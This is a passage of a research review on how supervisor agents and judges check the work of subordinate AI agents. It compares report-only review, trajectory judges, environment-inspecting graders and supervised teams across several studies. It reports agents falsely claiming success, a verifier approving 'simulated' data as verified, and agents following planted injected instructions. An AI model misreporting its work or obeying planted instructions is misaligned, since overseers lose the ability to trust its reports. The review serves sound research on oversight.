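For example, a subordinate might report that its leap-year program correctly identifies 1900 as a leap year. A supervisor that knows the rule can reject the work without running anything. *PACE* makes a matching exception for agents that hold private evidence. But when the supervisor and its subordinates are copies of one model, they probably have the same gaps in their general knowledge.

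Sometimes a supervisor knows only enough to suspect an error. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study created four items on a to-do list and reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14. The user asked how the total had suddenly grown so much. The agent then listed the files and counted ten. The user spotted the problem from the report, but getting the right number still required looking at the files.

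A report can also contain the work itself, as with the timetable that a supervisor can check against the rules in the task.

If the report is too thin, the supervisor can ask for more. In the study by Xu and colleagues, agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when asked directly, while a reader could answer 52.0% from their reports. The agents could therefore have supplied most of the missing information if asked. But a supervisor can't easily ask about a risk it has never heard of. The subordinate's answers will also repeat anything it has misunderstood.

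The wording of reports is the strongest evidence against the claim that a supervisor needs independent checks. Advani trained simple classifiers to separate false claims of success from true ones, using only the words of the agent's closing message. Given one false and one true claim from tasks outside the training data, a classifier rated the false one as more suspicious about 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

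Using only the text of the reports, one of these classifiers caught 72% of the false claims when it flagged the most suspicious 10% of messages. Half of its flags were false alarms. By the same arithmetic as before, about 98% of the claims it did not flag were true, up from 93% without the classifier.

Language models did not find these signs on their own. Advani had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, judge the same kind of runs. None scored above 0.65 with any prompt, although most prompts included the whole trajectory. The models tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of success. None of the five is current, so newer models may do better.

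The classifiers learned from thousands of earlier runs in which the database showed whether the agent's report was true, and a supervisor with only reports doesn't have that information. Their score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when they were moved between airline and retail tasks without retraining. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style also changed the verdict in 20% to 25% of cases. A report's wording can therefore help a supervisor decide which reports to check first, as long as someone keeps comparing reports with outcomes.

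### Reading an error as someone else's

There is another argument for report-only review, which does not depend on the supervisor having more information. It rests on the blind spot that *Self-Correction Bench* found in how models treat their own errors. The researchers put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and defined the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

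The 14 open models, none of which had reasoning training, had an average blind spot of 64.5%. A model would have a blind spot of 65% if it recovered from 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of the same errors in its own replies. Because the models could usually fix the errors, *Self-Correction Bench* attributes the gap to their training examples, which mostly show polished answers and very few corrections. Training one model on 5,306 examples containing corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

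A supervisor could therefore catch some of its subordinate's mistakes even if both are copies of the same model. *Self-Correction Bench* suggests that teams of agents may partly overcome the blind spot in this way. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the supervisor makes better use of information that was already there.

The advantage is probably much smaller in practice than 64.5% suggests. That figure comes from tests with known errors that the researchers had inserted, many of them simple. They also tested models on mistakes that the models had made themselves and failed to correct. When these mistakes were presented as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A supervisor built on the same model as its subordinate might therefore miss about nine in ten of the errors that the subordinate had missed. The model may lack the knowledge to recognise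 some of these errors in any text.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and a few did slightly better with errors in their own replies, so teams built on such models have less to gain from a fresh reader. Because every conversation in the main experiment contained an error, the results do not show how often a reviewer would reject a correct answer.

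## Reviewers compared by the evidence they can see

When subordinates send much the same report after good and bad work, a supervisor needs evidence beyond the report. In 2026, several research groups measured how much such evidence helps by giving reviewers different access to the same finished work. Even the reviewers with the least access could usually read the trajectory, so these experiments mostly test how much it helps to see the environment state as well, and are only indirect evidence about report-only review. They also rarely varied access alone, because a reviewer that can open files usually makes more model calls too and may have different instructions.

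### One judge model with different evidence

Setia and colleagues came closest to changing only the evidence. They had a language model judge whether an agent had caused harm, for example by stealing payment-card details or damaging files. One version, the trajectory judge, read the record of the agent's tool calls and its final message. The other, the state judge, could not see that record but had read-only tools for inspecting the environment the agent left behind. Both used the same model, definitions of harm and reasoning setting. However, the trajectory judge used a single call and the state judge used many, so extra computation may explain some of the difference in their results.

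The runs came from three sets of tasks. In one, the agent worked on files through a command line, and in another it used a web browser. The third, OS-Harm, covers general computer use and contributes 86 harmless runs to the comparison. The table shows which judge caught each of 127 confirmed harms.

| Tasks | Both judges | State judge only | Trajectory judge only | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
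| Files | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 | 44 |
| Browser | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 22 |
| OS-Harm | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 61 |
| All | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 | 127 |

The state judge caught 78% of the harms and the trajectory judge caught 60%. Setia and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented example. An agent emails a slide deck to the group its user named. The trajectory looks routine, but the group's membership list includes an address outside the company.

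The state judge's lead came entirely from the file and browser tasks. The browser result is less certain because the state judge gave no verdict on 26 of the 75 browser runs, and the table leaves those out. On OS-Harm, the trajectory judge did slightly better, catching 41 harms to the state judge's 39. But there it also saw a caption describing the final screen, so it had some evidence from the environment.

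The two judges often missed different harms, so flagging a run when either one objected caught 86% of the harms, but it also raised more false alarms. On the 86 OS-Harm runs labelled harmless, the trajectory judge raised 6 false alarms, the state judge 14, and the two together 15. Adding the state judge to the trajectory judge on OS-Harm caught six more harms and raised nine more false alarms. Some of those nine runs may have been harmful, because the people who labelled OS-Harm worked from the trajectories and could have missed a harm that was visible only in the environment.

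The judges' verdicts were also more reliable when they agreed. On OS-Harm, they agreed on 84% of the runs and were wrong on 15% of those, whereas the combined verdict was wrong on 20% of all runs.

Setia and colleagues also gave a single judge both the trajectory and the tools. In principle, this judge had all the information the other two had between them. But on OS-Harm it caught 69% of the harms, compared with 77% for the two separate judges, and it raised almost as many false alarms. On the other two sets, the gaps were only one or two runs.

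This is probably because the judge with both sources investigated less. It made an average of 12.6 tool calls per OS-Harm run, while the state judge made 24.1 with the same budget. In one browser run, the state judge found the harm, but the judge that could also read the trajectory reported no harm. The trajectory was still useful, since the state judge caught only 64% of the harms on OS-Harm without it. Reading a subordinate's account before checking the work may make a supervisor check less thoroughly.

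### Opening the finished files

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared graders of agents' investment-banking work. The agents had produced spreadsheets, slides and other documents for 24 tasks that take a banker five hours on average. Each task came with a list of roughly 100 yes-or-no requirements, 2,464 in all. Two bankers independently judged whether the finished files met each requirement. They agreed on 92.1% of the requirements, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. The agents had missed about a third of the requirements.

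Dücker and colleagues built a grading agent called Gandalf. After another agent has finished its work, Gandalf examines a copy of the files. It can open them in their original formats, run code on them and query the data sources that agent used. For example, it can follow a formula from one sheet of a workbook to another. Gandalf runs under a separate user account, and its tools cannot change the other agent's work, so it can't accidentally repair or damage what it is grading. For each requirement, it returns a verdict, its reasoning and the evidence it checked.

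The three rival graders have less access to the evidence or follow a more rigid procedure. AutoRubric reads the trajectory, including the tool outputs, but cannot open the files. Archipelago compares the files before and after the work, extracts the text of those that changed, and grades that text. Agent-as-a-Judge reads the files with its own tools in a planned sequence of steps.

The researchers also tested all four on 396 requirements from personal-assistant tasks, such as managing a calendar and sending messages. In the table, an error is a verdict that differs from the human one, and the cost covers grading all 24 tasks in a set once. Every grader used Gemini 3 Flash.

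| Grader | Main evidence | Errors, banking | Errors, assistant tasks | Cost, banking | Cost, assistant tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Original files, data tools and trajectory | 9.2% | 5.3% | $9.81 | $7.68 |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% | $46.73 | $1.53 |
| AutoRubric | Trajectory | 11.1% | 7.6% | $80.92 | $1.43 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, through its own tools | 18.5% | 19.8% | $53.25 | $12.12 |

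AutoRubric came within about two percentage points of Gandalf on both sets without opening any files. It did best on requirements that could be checked from one tool call. For example, the trajectory records the command that wrote a figure, so AutoRubric could judge whether the figure matched its source nearly as accurately as Gandalf, with an error rate of 5.9% to Gandalf's 4.8%. AutoRubric fell further behind on requirements that depend on how the finished file turned out. Its error rate was 16.2% on accounting conventions, compared with Gandalf's 10.9%, and 11.8% on calculated figures, compared with 7.0%.

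This result limits how much importance to give to inspecting the environment, but it does not contradict the claim about independent evidence, because tools produced much of what AutoRubric read. A supervisor with only the final report would have seen none of that tool output.

Extracted text worked much better for banking documents than for the assistant tasks, where Archipelago rejected about half of the requirements that the agents had met. A likely reason is that much of the evidence in those tasks was in actions the agents took with their tools, such as sending a message, which a text extract may not capture.

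These comparisons tested whole systems, so they do not isolate the effect of access. For example, Gandalf was given written guidance on banking conventions that its rivals lacked. When Dücker and colleagues removed the guidance, the data tools or both, Gandalf's accuracy barely changed. They suggest that the data tools added little because the first agent had already copied the source data into its files and because many requirements stated the expected value. Agent-as-a-Judge could also open the files, but it wrongly accepted 296 of the 831 unmet requirements, compared with about 115 for Gandalf.

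### Inspecting applications and web sources

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a model judge with programs that read the internal state of desktop applications. The model judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, then examined screenshots from the steps that seemed most relevant, and could request more. People also judged whether the agent had completed its task in each of 120 finished runs. The programs agreed with them on 113 runs, and the model judge agreed with them on 95.

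Small mistakes can be almost invisible in a screenshot. In one spreadsheet, an agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two adjacent cells but typed both words into one. The sheet looked about right, but a program could read exactly what each cell contained.

The experiment changed the type of reviewer as well as the evidence, so part of the gap may come from using an exact program instead of a model. The choice of tasks also helped the programs, because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks with requirements that a program could not reliably check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram joined the right two boxes.

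In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the same two models judge 516 finished runs on 155 tasks, both with and without tools. Each model could always read the record of the run, and the tools also let it search the web or inspect a reconstruction of the environment as the agent had left it. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms.

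| Type of task | GPT-5 mini without tools | GPT-5 mini with tools | DeepSeek V3.2 without tools | DeepSeek V3.2 with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web research | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep web research | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| Presentations | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Text documents | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
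| Spreadsheets | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Average | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Tools improved every score, most of all for presentations. Agents edited the office documents by clicking and typing in ordinary software, and a reviewer can tell little about the finished slide from a list of clicks. Setia and colleagues make the same point about their browser tasks, where a reader can tell what a typed command does from its text but can't do the same with a click.

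Some of these scores are less impressive than they look. Successes and failures were about equally common in the file and database tasks, so a judge that gave every run the same verdict could score around 67. GPT-5 mini with tools, for example, scored 67.3 on the database tasks.

A stronger model can partly make up for a lack of tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 from the record alone, higher than GPT-5 mini with tools and only slightly lower than DeepSeek with tools. Shi and colleagues had the budget to test only two models with tools, so their results don't show how much tools would have helped Gemini.

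Allowing DeepSeek more rounds of tool use raised its scores on every type of task where the researchers tried it. More reasoning helped less consistently. GPT-5 mini's score rose from 72.4 to 76.0 with medium reasoning but was only 73.8 with high reasoning, and DeepSeek did no better with reasoning turned on.

### Why reviewers with access still make mistakes

Reviewers can have the right evidence in front of them and still draw the wrong conclusion. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent working on a program that had mistaken some Mercurial repositories for Git ones. (Both systems store versions of code.) Two of the possible next steps immediately rewrote the whole file. The researchers preferred the step that retested the reported cases first, because earlier output had shown that the repair could break things that already worked.

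Three versions of a reviewer had to choose the next step in a program repair. The first saw the proposed steps without their results, and chose wrongly because it favoured visible progress on the reported bug. The second also saw the tool output that each step would produce. It considered error handling but overlooked the requirement that GitHub addresses without the ending ".git" still count as Git, and it also chose wrongly. The third saw the tool outputs, wrote itself a checklist of what the repair must preserve, and chose correctly. The researchers picked this single decision as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often tool outputs or checklists make the difference.

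A larger experiment in the same paper also suggests that models make poor use of long records. MiniMax-M2.7 tried to fix each of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified three times, and at least one attempt succeeded on 82.2% of them. When the model compared the full trajectories of the three attempts and picked one, its choice fixed only 75.9% of the bugs, barely more than the 75.5% it fixed with a single attempt.

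Reviewers may also trust the wrong part of the evidence. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that write a checking program for a task before anyone has attempted it. In a customer-service task, one such program accepted a run because the customer had given a date of birth in the conversation, although the database contained no record of an identity check. The researchers' own system, also called Veritas, tells the agent to trust the database over the conversation when the two conflict, and the resulting program rejected the run.

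Missing domain knowledge causes the opposite error, rejecting correct work. One agent's program rejected a correct airline booking that included a free bag. After the agent gained access to a library of industry rules, it found one that tied the baggage allowance to membership, and its new program accepted the booking.

The generated programs erred mainly by rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Veritas's programs accepted only 45% of the solutions known to be correct. A supervisor with such a checker would send back more than half of the correct work it received.

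Extra information could make the programs' verdicts less accurate. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the verdicts matched the official ones on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the customer-service tasks, Veritas scored 0.79, and the same coding agent without any of Veritas's additions scored 0.56. When the researchers removed Veritas's general advice on writing checks, such as judging outcomes and being no stricter than necessary, its score fell to 0.25. The agent still had the rules and a description of the evidence, but without the advice it wrote more checks and rejected more correct work.

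Some checkers return no verdict. When they worked, the checkers written by an agent called pi agreed best with the official verdicts on Terminal-Bench, scoring 0.67. But 67 of the 189 attempts received no verdict, and counting those as errors reduced the score to 0.05.

Official benchmark checkers more often make the opposite mistake of accepting wrong work. In DeepSWE, a programming benchmark with hand-written checks, Zhang and colleagues removed one block of changes from a correct solution to each task. On 36 of 106 tasks, the altered solution still got full marks.

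Checking programs can also have bugs. Wei and colleagues ran their programs on 450 practice tasks and traced 76 disagreements with a model judge to faults in the programs. One program looked for photo tags in the wrong database file and marked four completed requirements as failures. After an automated process repaired such faults, the programs' agreement with people on the 120-run test rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. The model judge agreed with people on 79% of the runs, so the repairs increased the programs' lead over it from about 6 percentage points to about 15.

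The balance between the two types of mistake also depends on the model. With GPT-6.1-Sol instead of Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf wrongly accepted about 22 unmet banking requirements, down from 115. But it wrongly rejected about 266 requirements that the agents had met, up from 111. Its overall score hardly changed, so someone designing a supervisor would need to look at the two error rates separately.

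### What the checks cost

Inspecting the work directly can be cheaper than reading the trajectory. Producing the 24 pieces of banking work cost $14.36 in model use. Grading them with Gandalf, which inspects the work, cost 0.7 times as much. Grading them from the trajectory with AutoRubric, which sends the whole trajectory to the model again for every requirement, cost 5.6 times as much. When Dücker and colleagues tried AutoRubric with the more expensive GPT-5.4, grading a single task cost $189, and they stopped the test.

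Gandalf saves money by checking about 50 requirements in one session, so it doesn't reopen the files for each one. Checking them in groups of 16 was slightly more accurate but cost two and a half times as much. Groups of four cost seven times as much and were no more accurate than groups of 16. On the assistant tasks, AutoRubric cost less than a fifth as much as Gandalf.

In the study by Setia and colleagues, the state judge cost about 51 cents per run with GPT-4.1, compared with 27 cents for the judge that had both sources and made fewer tool calls. With a DeepSeek model, the state judge cost 3.6 cents and took about two and a half minutes per run, while the judge with both sources cost 2.1 cents.

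Checking every step of a subordinate's work is much harder to justify. When MiniMax-M2.7 proposed several actions at each step and chose among them, the cost rose to 3.35 times that of working without checks, and it solved no more bugs. Zou and colleagues then trained a small model to pick which steps to check. It picked 3.4% of all steps, and the share of bugs solved rose from 75.5% to 77.2% at 1.09 times the cost, excluding the cost of running the small model. The gain is modest, since results varied by about a point between repeated runs. In a separate single run, checking only when the agent was finishing covered 4% of steps and solved 76.6% of the bugs at 1.29 times the cost.

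### Which evidence suits which error

The best evidence for a supervisor depends on where a mistake would leave a trace.

| Type of error | Evidence that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| Wrong contents in a file or application | The file or application itself |
| A figure copied wrongly from a source | The source, with either the file or the trajectory |
| Missing data | The trajectory, or a copy of the environment from before the work |
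| A harmful action that changed nothing lasting | The trajectory |
| An effect that has yet to happen | The trajectory, or a later look at the environment |
| A false statement about the world | An outside source |
| Poor layout or a badly drawn diagram | The page as a reader would see it |
| A breach of an unstated rule | The work, plus knowledge of the rule |

Most of the harms that only the trajectory judge caught left the environment unchanged. In eight of the ten cases, all from OS-Harm, the harm was that the agent followed an instruction. In three of those eight, someone had planted the instruction in the material the agent was reading. A supervisor that inspects only the results cannot see a failed attempt or a dangerous step that the agent later undid.

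Deletions are also hard to see from the final state. In one run, an agent erased documents, and the state judge could not tell them from documents that had never existed, although the trajectory contained the delete command. In another, an agent set up a program to record keystrokes, but the effect had not appeared by the time the state judge looked. The judge that saw both the trajectory and the final state caught the harm in both runs.

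Zhang and colleagues found 24 airline tasks in a customer-service benchmark where the correct solution left the database unchanged. An agent that did nothing received full marks on 23 of them. A supervisor would have to read the conversation with the customer to tell a proper refusal from an idle agent.

Appearance is hard to judge even for reviewers that can open the original files. On the banking requirements about fonts, colours and layout, all four graders were wrong between 16% and 25% of the time. Gandalf, which had access to the original files, outperformed AutoRubric by less than one percentage point.

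## Supervisors in working agent teams

A grader only inspects finished files, but a supervisor in a working team also divides up the task, writes the briefs, combines the answers and decides when to stop. It can therefore introduce errors as well as miss them, and when it does notice one, the team still has to correct it. Studies of whole teams cover all of this at once, so they are more realistic than the grading experiments but harder to interpret.

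### Searching directly or through a subordinate

*Lost in Delegation* comes close to testing report-only review in a working team, because its supervisors saw only their subordinates' final answers. The researchers asked for easily checked facts, usually about several items at once, such as the release years of books, the growth rates of national economies and the ages at which people won Nobel Prizes.

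In one arrangement, a single agent searched the web itself. In another, called forced delegation, a supervisor with no search tool had to send each item to a subordinate, which searched and sent back an answer. In a third, the supervisor could choose between delegating and answering from memory. The supervisor and its subordinates always ran on the same model. The researchers tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on facts from before and after the models' training. The table gives average accuracy.

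| Arrangement | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| One agent without search | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| One agent with search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Supervisor may delegate | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Supervisor must delegate | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Forced delegation lowered accuracy by nine points on newer facts but did not lower it on older ones. The effect varied by model. GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates fell from 0.89 to 0.35, while a Qwen3 model did better with forced delegation in six of its eight tests.

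Some of the errors began in the supervisor's brief. One request included *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, without saying what kind of work it was. GPT-5 told its subordinate to find the release year of the Lord Huron song with that title, and the subordinate correctly answered 2015. Checking that answer against the web would have confirmed it, because the mistake was in the question. For *The Calamity Club*, another 2026 novel, GPT-5 asked about a film. The subordinate came across the novel three times in its search results but guessed 1913, and the supervisor accepted that. A single agent can make the same wrong assumption, but it sees the search results that contradict the assumption.

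Other errors came from failures that subordinates did not report. In one case, the supervisor told a subordinate to use the World Bank's website, which blocked the visit. The subordinate didn't mention this, so the supervisor kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. When a website blocked a page, single agents got 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% under forced delegation. The affected items may have differed between the two arrangements, so some of this gap may come from harder items under delegation.

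The researchers then told subordinates to report any page they couldn't open. With this instruction, when supervisors had to delegate requests for recent growth rates, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 0.35 to 0.44, but that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 0.73 to 0.64. Each test had only 30 requests, so either change could be chance, and the experiment doesn't show whether fuller reports help.

Supervisors sometimes rejected a right answer because they recalled a wrong one. A subordinate correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but its supervisor recalled the year as 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." This was rare, as supervisors challenged only 0.2% to 0.3% of right answers, compared with about 3% of all answers. Most of their challenges were therefore to wrong answers.

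That is some evidence against the claim that a supervisor needs independent evidence to catch errors, although some of the challenged answers may have been admissions that the subordinate had found nothing. The supervisors also challenged far too few answers to make much difference, since about a third of the final answers on newer facts were wrong. They more often sent the same question out again, without regard to whether the answer was right. On newer facts, they repeated 8.6% of all questions and 8.8% of those a subordinate had already answered correctly.

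### Evidence that nobody acted on

A supervisor could avoid some of these problems by reading the whole trajectory, but this would fill its working memory, which delegation is meant to prevent. It also may not be enough, because agents often fail to use evidence they already have.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Most of the runs came from either Magentic-One, in which a supervisor directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code, or CaptainAgent, in which a manager puts together a group of specialists for each task. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude read the full record of each run and find the earliest error that led to the failure. Claude also noted whether anything in the record contradicted that error, and what the agents did about it.

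| What happened before the run failed | Runs, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Something in the trajectory contradicted the error | 68 |
| – an agent acted on this evidence | 7 |
| – an agent acknowledged it but carried on | 19 |
| – an agent received it but never mentioned it | 41 |
| – no agent saw it | 1 |
| An agent, tool or verifier flagged that something was wrong | 29 |
| The team responded, usually by retrying or making a new plan | 34 |
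| The response removed part of the error | 4 |
| The response removed the whole error | 0 |

The trajectory therefore contained evidence contradicting the error in 72% of the runs, and in 88% of those runs an agent had the evidence but did not act on it. In one run, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Noticing a problem did not reliably help either. Magentic-One's supervisor keeps a record of progress, which often showed that the team was repeating the same steps. The supervisor would then make a new plan based on the same false belief, and the team would get stuck again in a slightly different way. To fix this, a supervisor has to find the false belief and remove it from the plan, as well as order another attempt.

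The zero in the last row partly reflects how the errors were selected. Every run in the sample had failed, and Claude recorded only errors that lasted long enough to cause the failure, so an error that a team had fully corrected would not normally appear in the table. The study therefore shows how errors survive, but not how often supervisors catch them. Some errors in these runs were corrected. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 11 of those the marked mistake came earlier than the error Claude chose. In most of these 11 runs, the agents had repaired the marked mistake and then failed because of a different one.

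There are other reasons for caution. The researchers checked those 11 cases by hand but report no systematic human check of Claude's records, though the error Claude chose was within one step of the human label in 59% of the labelled runs. A reader who knows that a run failed can also spot a contradiction more easily than an agent in the middle of the task. In over half of the Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the supervisor before it could make its final decision, and the test software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

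Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the errors. They did not rerun any of the tasks with such a judge, so it is unclear how many failures it would have prevented. The practical lesson is that a supervisor with access to evidence also has to compare it with what the team currently believes, and change the plan when the two conflict.

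A comparison with successful runs supports this. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) used language models to label 3,211 failed runs and 500 successful ones, in which open-weight models discussed a problem over several rounds. Even among the successful runs, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of each group, but agents held on to a wrong understanding of the problem in 60% of failed runs and only 8% of successful ones. Some such difference is inevitable, since a team that drops a wrong idea is more likely to succeed.

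### What a verification failure can mean

Many studies of agent teams describe failures using MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* For the first version, experts examined five systems on 150 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure, according to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a later version that covers 1,642 trajectories from seven systems. MAST sorts the failures into three groups: system design, misunderstandings between agents, and verification of the work.

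*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses these categories to break down failures and attributes 23.5% of them to verification. Missing or incomplete checks make up 8.2% and incorrect checks 9.1%. By this count, adding checks where there were none would address fewer failures than improving existing checks.

Cemri and colleagues tried giving agents clearer roles and changing how the team was organised, but found that this was not sufficient. In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, they also argued that better models would not be enough, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly designed organisation. Models have improved a great deal since they wrote this, so the prediction needs testing again on current ones.

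Claude labelled 44 of the 95 runs in the study by Wang and colleagues "incorrect verification", but this label doesn't specify what the verifier should have checked. In 16 of those runs, the original error was something an agent had made up, so the verifier needed to ask for a source. In another 16, it was a bad decision. In six, it was a garbled handover, and the verifier approved a solution to the wrong task. CaptainAgent's manager caused several of these garbled handovers by giving its group a task that differed from the user's, much as GPT-5 did when it asked about a song.

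*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which studies agents that work for different people and hold private information, includes a category called "detection without consequence". That category fits the supervisors that noticed a loop but kept the belief that caused it. An instruction to "verify the work" does not specify what a supervisor should do after a check fails.

### Teams with and without a supervisor

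The main evidence in favour of supervisors comes from Kim and colleagues, who compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Their experiment covered six sets of tasks and up to nine models, with the same tools and matched computing budgets. In their "independent" teams, agents work separately and the system joins their answers without comparing them. These teams had an "error amplification" factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a central supervisor. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to supervisors catching errors before combining the answers.

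These figures suggest that a supervisor prevents about three-quarters of errors, but they are not ratios of wrong answers. The factor measures how much extra work results from failures of coordination, and Kim and colleagues estimate it from the tokens, or small units of text, in the agents' records. They define a separate factor for failed tasks:

task-level factor = share of tasks the team fails / share of tasks a single agent fails

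They put this factor at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, so teams differ much less on this measure. The values in the table's third column come from applying the formula to the average success rates, and are slightly lower for some teams.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Task-level factor | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
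| Agents with a supervisor | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Agents that debate, no supervisor | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Supervisor, and agents also message each other | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Teams with a supervisor failed 53.7% of tasks, compared with 63.0% for independent teams. The improvement is worthwhile, but it only brings teams back to the level of one agent working alone. Agents that debated without a supervisor did about as well as supervised teams. Independent teams are also a weak baseline because their answers are never compared, even by a majority vote.

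The trace-level factor was a poor predictor of success on its own after Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams (p = 0.66). They used one value of the factor for each kind of team across all six sets of tasks, so the effect of error amplification is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between the teams. The factor did help predict success in combination with how well a single agent performed.

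Other measurements better indicate which mistakes a supervisor can catch. Teams whose agents or supervisor cross-checked answers made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while teams whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more. Contradictions affected 12.3% to 18.7% of single agents' work, compared with 9.1% for teams with a supervisor. Omissions of relevant information affected 15.8% to 25.2% of single agents' work, compared with 8.3% with a supervisor. The difference was smaller for accumulated numerical errors, at 20.9% to 24.1% for single agents and 18.3% with a supervisor.

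A supervisor can find many contradictions and omissions by comparing reports. If two subordinates give different revenue figures for the same company, at least one of them is wrong. The supervisor is checking each report against one written by a different agent, so catching errors this way is consistent with the claim about independent evidence. Comparing reports works less well when both subordinates run on the same model and make the same mistake.

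The value of a supervisor also depended on the task. On financial research, success rose from 34.9% with one agent to 63.1% with a supervised team. But every kind of team, including those without supervisors, beat the single agent by at least 57%, so most of the gain probably came from dividing up the research. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, success fell from 56.8% with one agent to 28.2% with a supervised team. A single agent could look up a recipe and make the item in three steps, while the supervisor assigned looking up the recipe, checking the materials and making the item to separate agents.

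Improving the subordinates helped more than improving the supervisor. On web research, teams with strong subordinates and a weak supervisor outperformed teams with the reverse, for all three companies' models. Kim and colleagues' journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, gives most prominence to the finding that extra agents are unlikely to help once a single agent's success rate reaches around 45%. The strongest current models exceed that rate on many tasks, so accuracy alone may often be a weak reason to add a supervisor.

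A team can also raise more false alarms than one agent. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* describes a test of decision support for a simulated Mars rover. Teams running on GPT-5.5 reported an average of 6.1 hazards that were not on the expected list, compared with 3.8 for a single agent.

Access to evidence mattered much more than hierarchy in the experiments by Pitre and colleagues. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, giving agents document retrieval cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Putting the agents in a hierarchy made them switch between answers less often but did not reduce failures overall. Retrieval probably helped the agents find the right answers in the first place as well as correct one another, so the drop in failures does not measure error-catching alone.

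### Reviewing proofs without a proof checker

Sometimes a team has no outside signal. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system of agents built to work on an open problem about sending messages over an unreliable connection. Alice and Bob exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them. The problem is to find the largest share of the bits that the adversary can erase while still leaving Bob able to learn Alice's message. Earlier work had shown that the answer lies between 3/5 and 2/3.

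The proofs of VP ≠ VNP came with versions that Lean could check, but this system wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language and had no proof checker. Instead, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed every claimed solution, and the system accepted a proof only if all three approved it.

In three runs that took 186 hours and cost $5,694, twelve proof attempts reached the reviewers and none passed. In ten of those cases, the system recorded a rejection because Claude's review produced an error or was unreadable. Those ten attempts would have been rejected even if they were correct, and nothing alerted the researchers at the time. A supervisor that rejects everything never lets an error through, so its developers also need to test whether it accepts correct work.

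Gemini approved three proofs that GPT rejected. All three concluded that the answer was 2/3, and Gemini called one "mathematically rigorous, complete, and elegantly resolves the open problem". If Gemini had been the only reviewer, the system would have announced a solution three times. Xu and colleagues see this as an argument for using reviewers from different companies. However, no expert judged the three proofs, and the researchers did not test whether Gemini would have rejected any of them on a second review.

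GPT may well have caught real errors here without independent evidence, because a written proof contains the reasoning a reviewer needs to check, whereas a report of "fixed, all tests pass" leaves out the tests. But when the reviewers disagreed, the system had no way to find out which was right.

The reviews also caused a problem in the system's library of small results, which it kept for later attempts and collected from reviews as well as proofs. Of the 93 results it added, 24 came from reviews that had rejected a proof. One stored result stated that a calculation gives 4/9, "not 5/8". A reviewer had written this to correct one proof, but the library stored it as an established fact. Of the answers the library gave to later agents, 11.8% cited at least one result of this kind. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether this made the later proofs worse. A team that saves its supervisor's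 criticisms should also save a record of the work each one referred to.

### A manager agent in a real business

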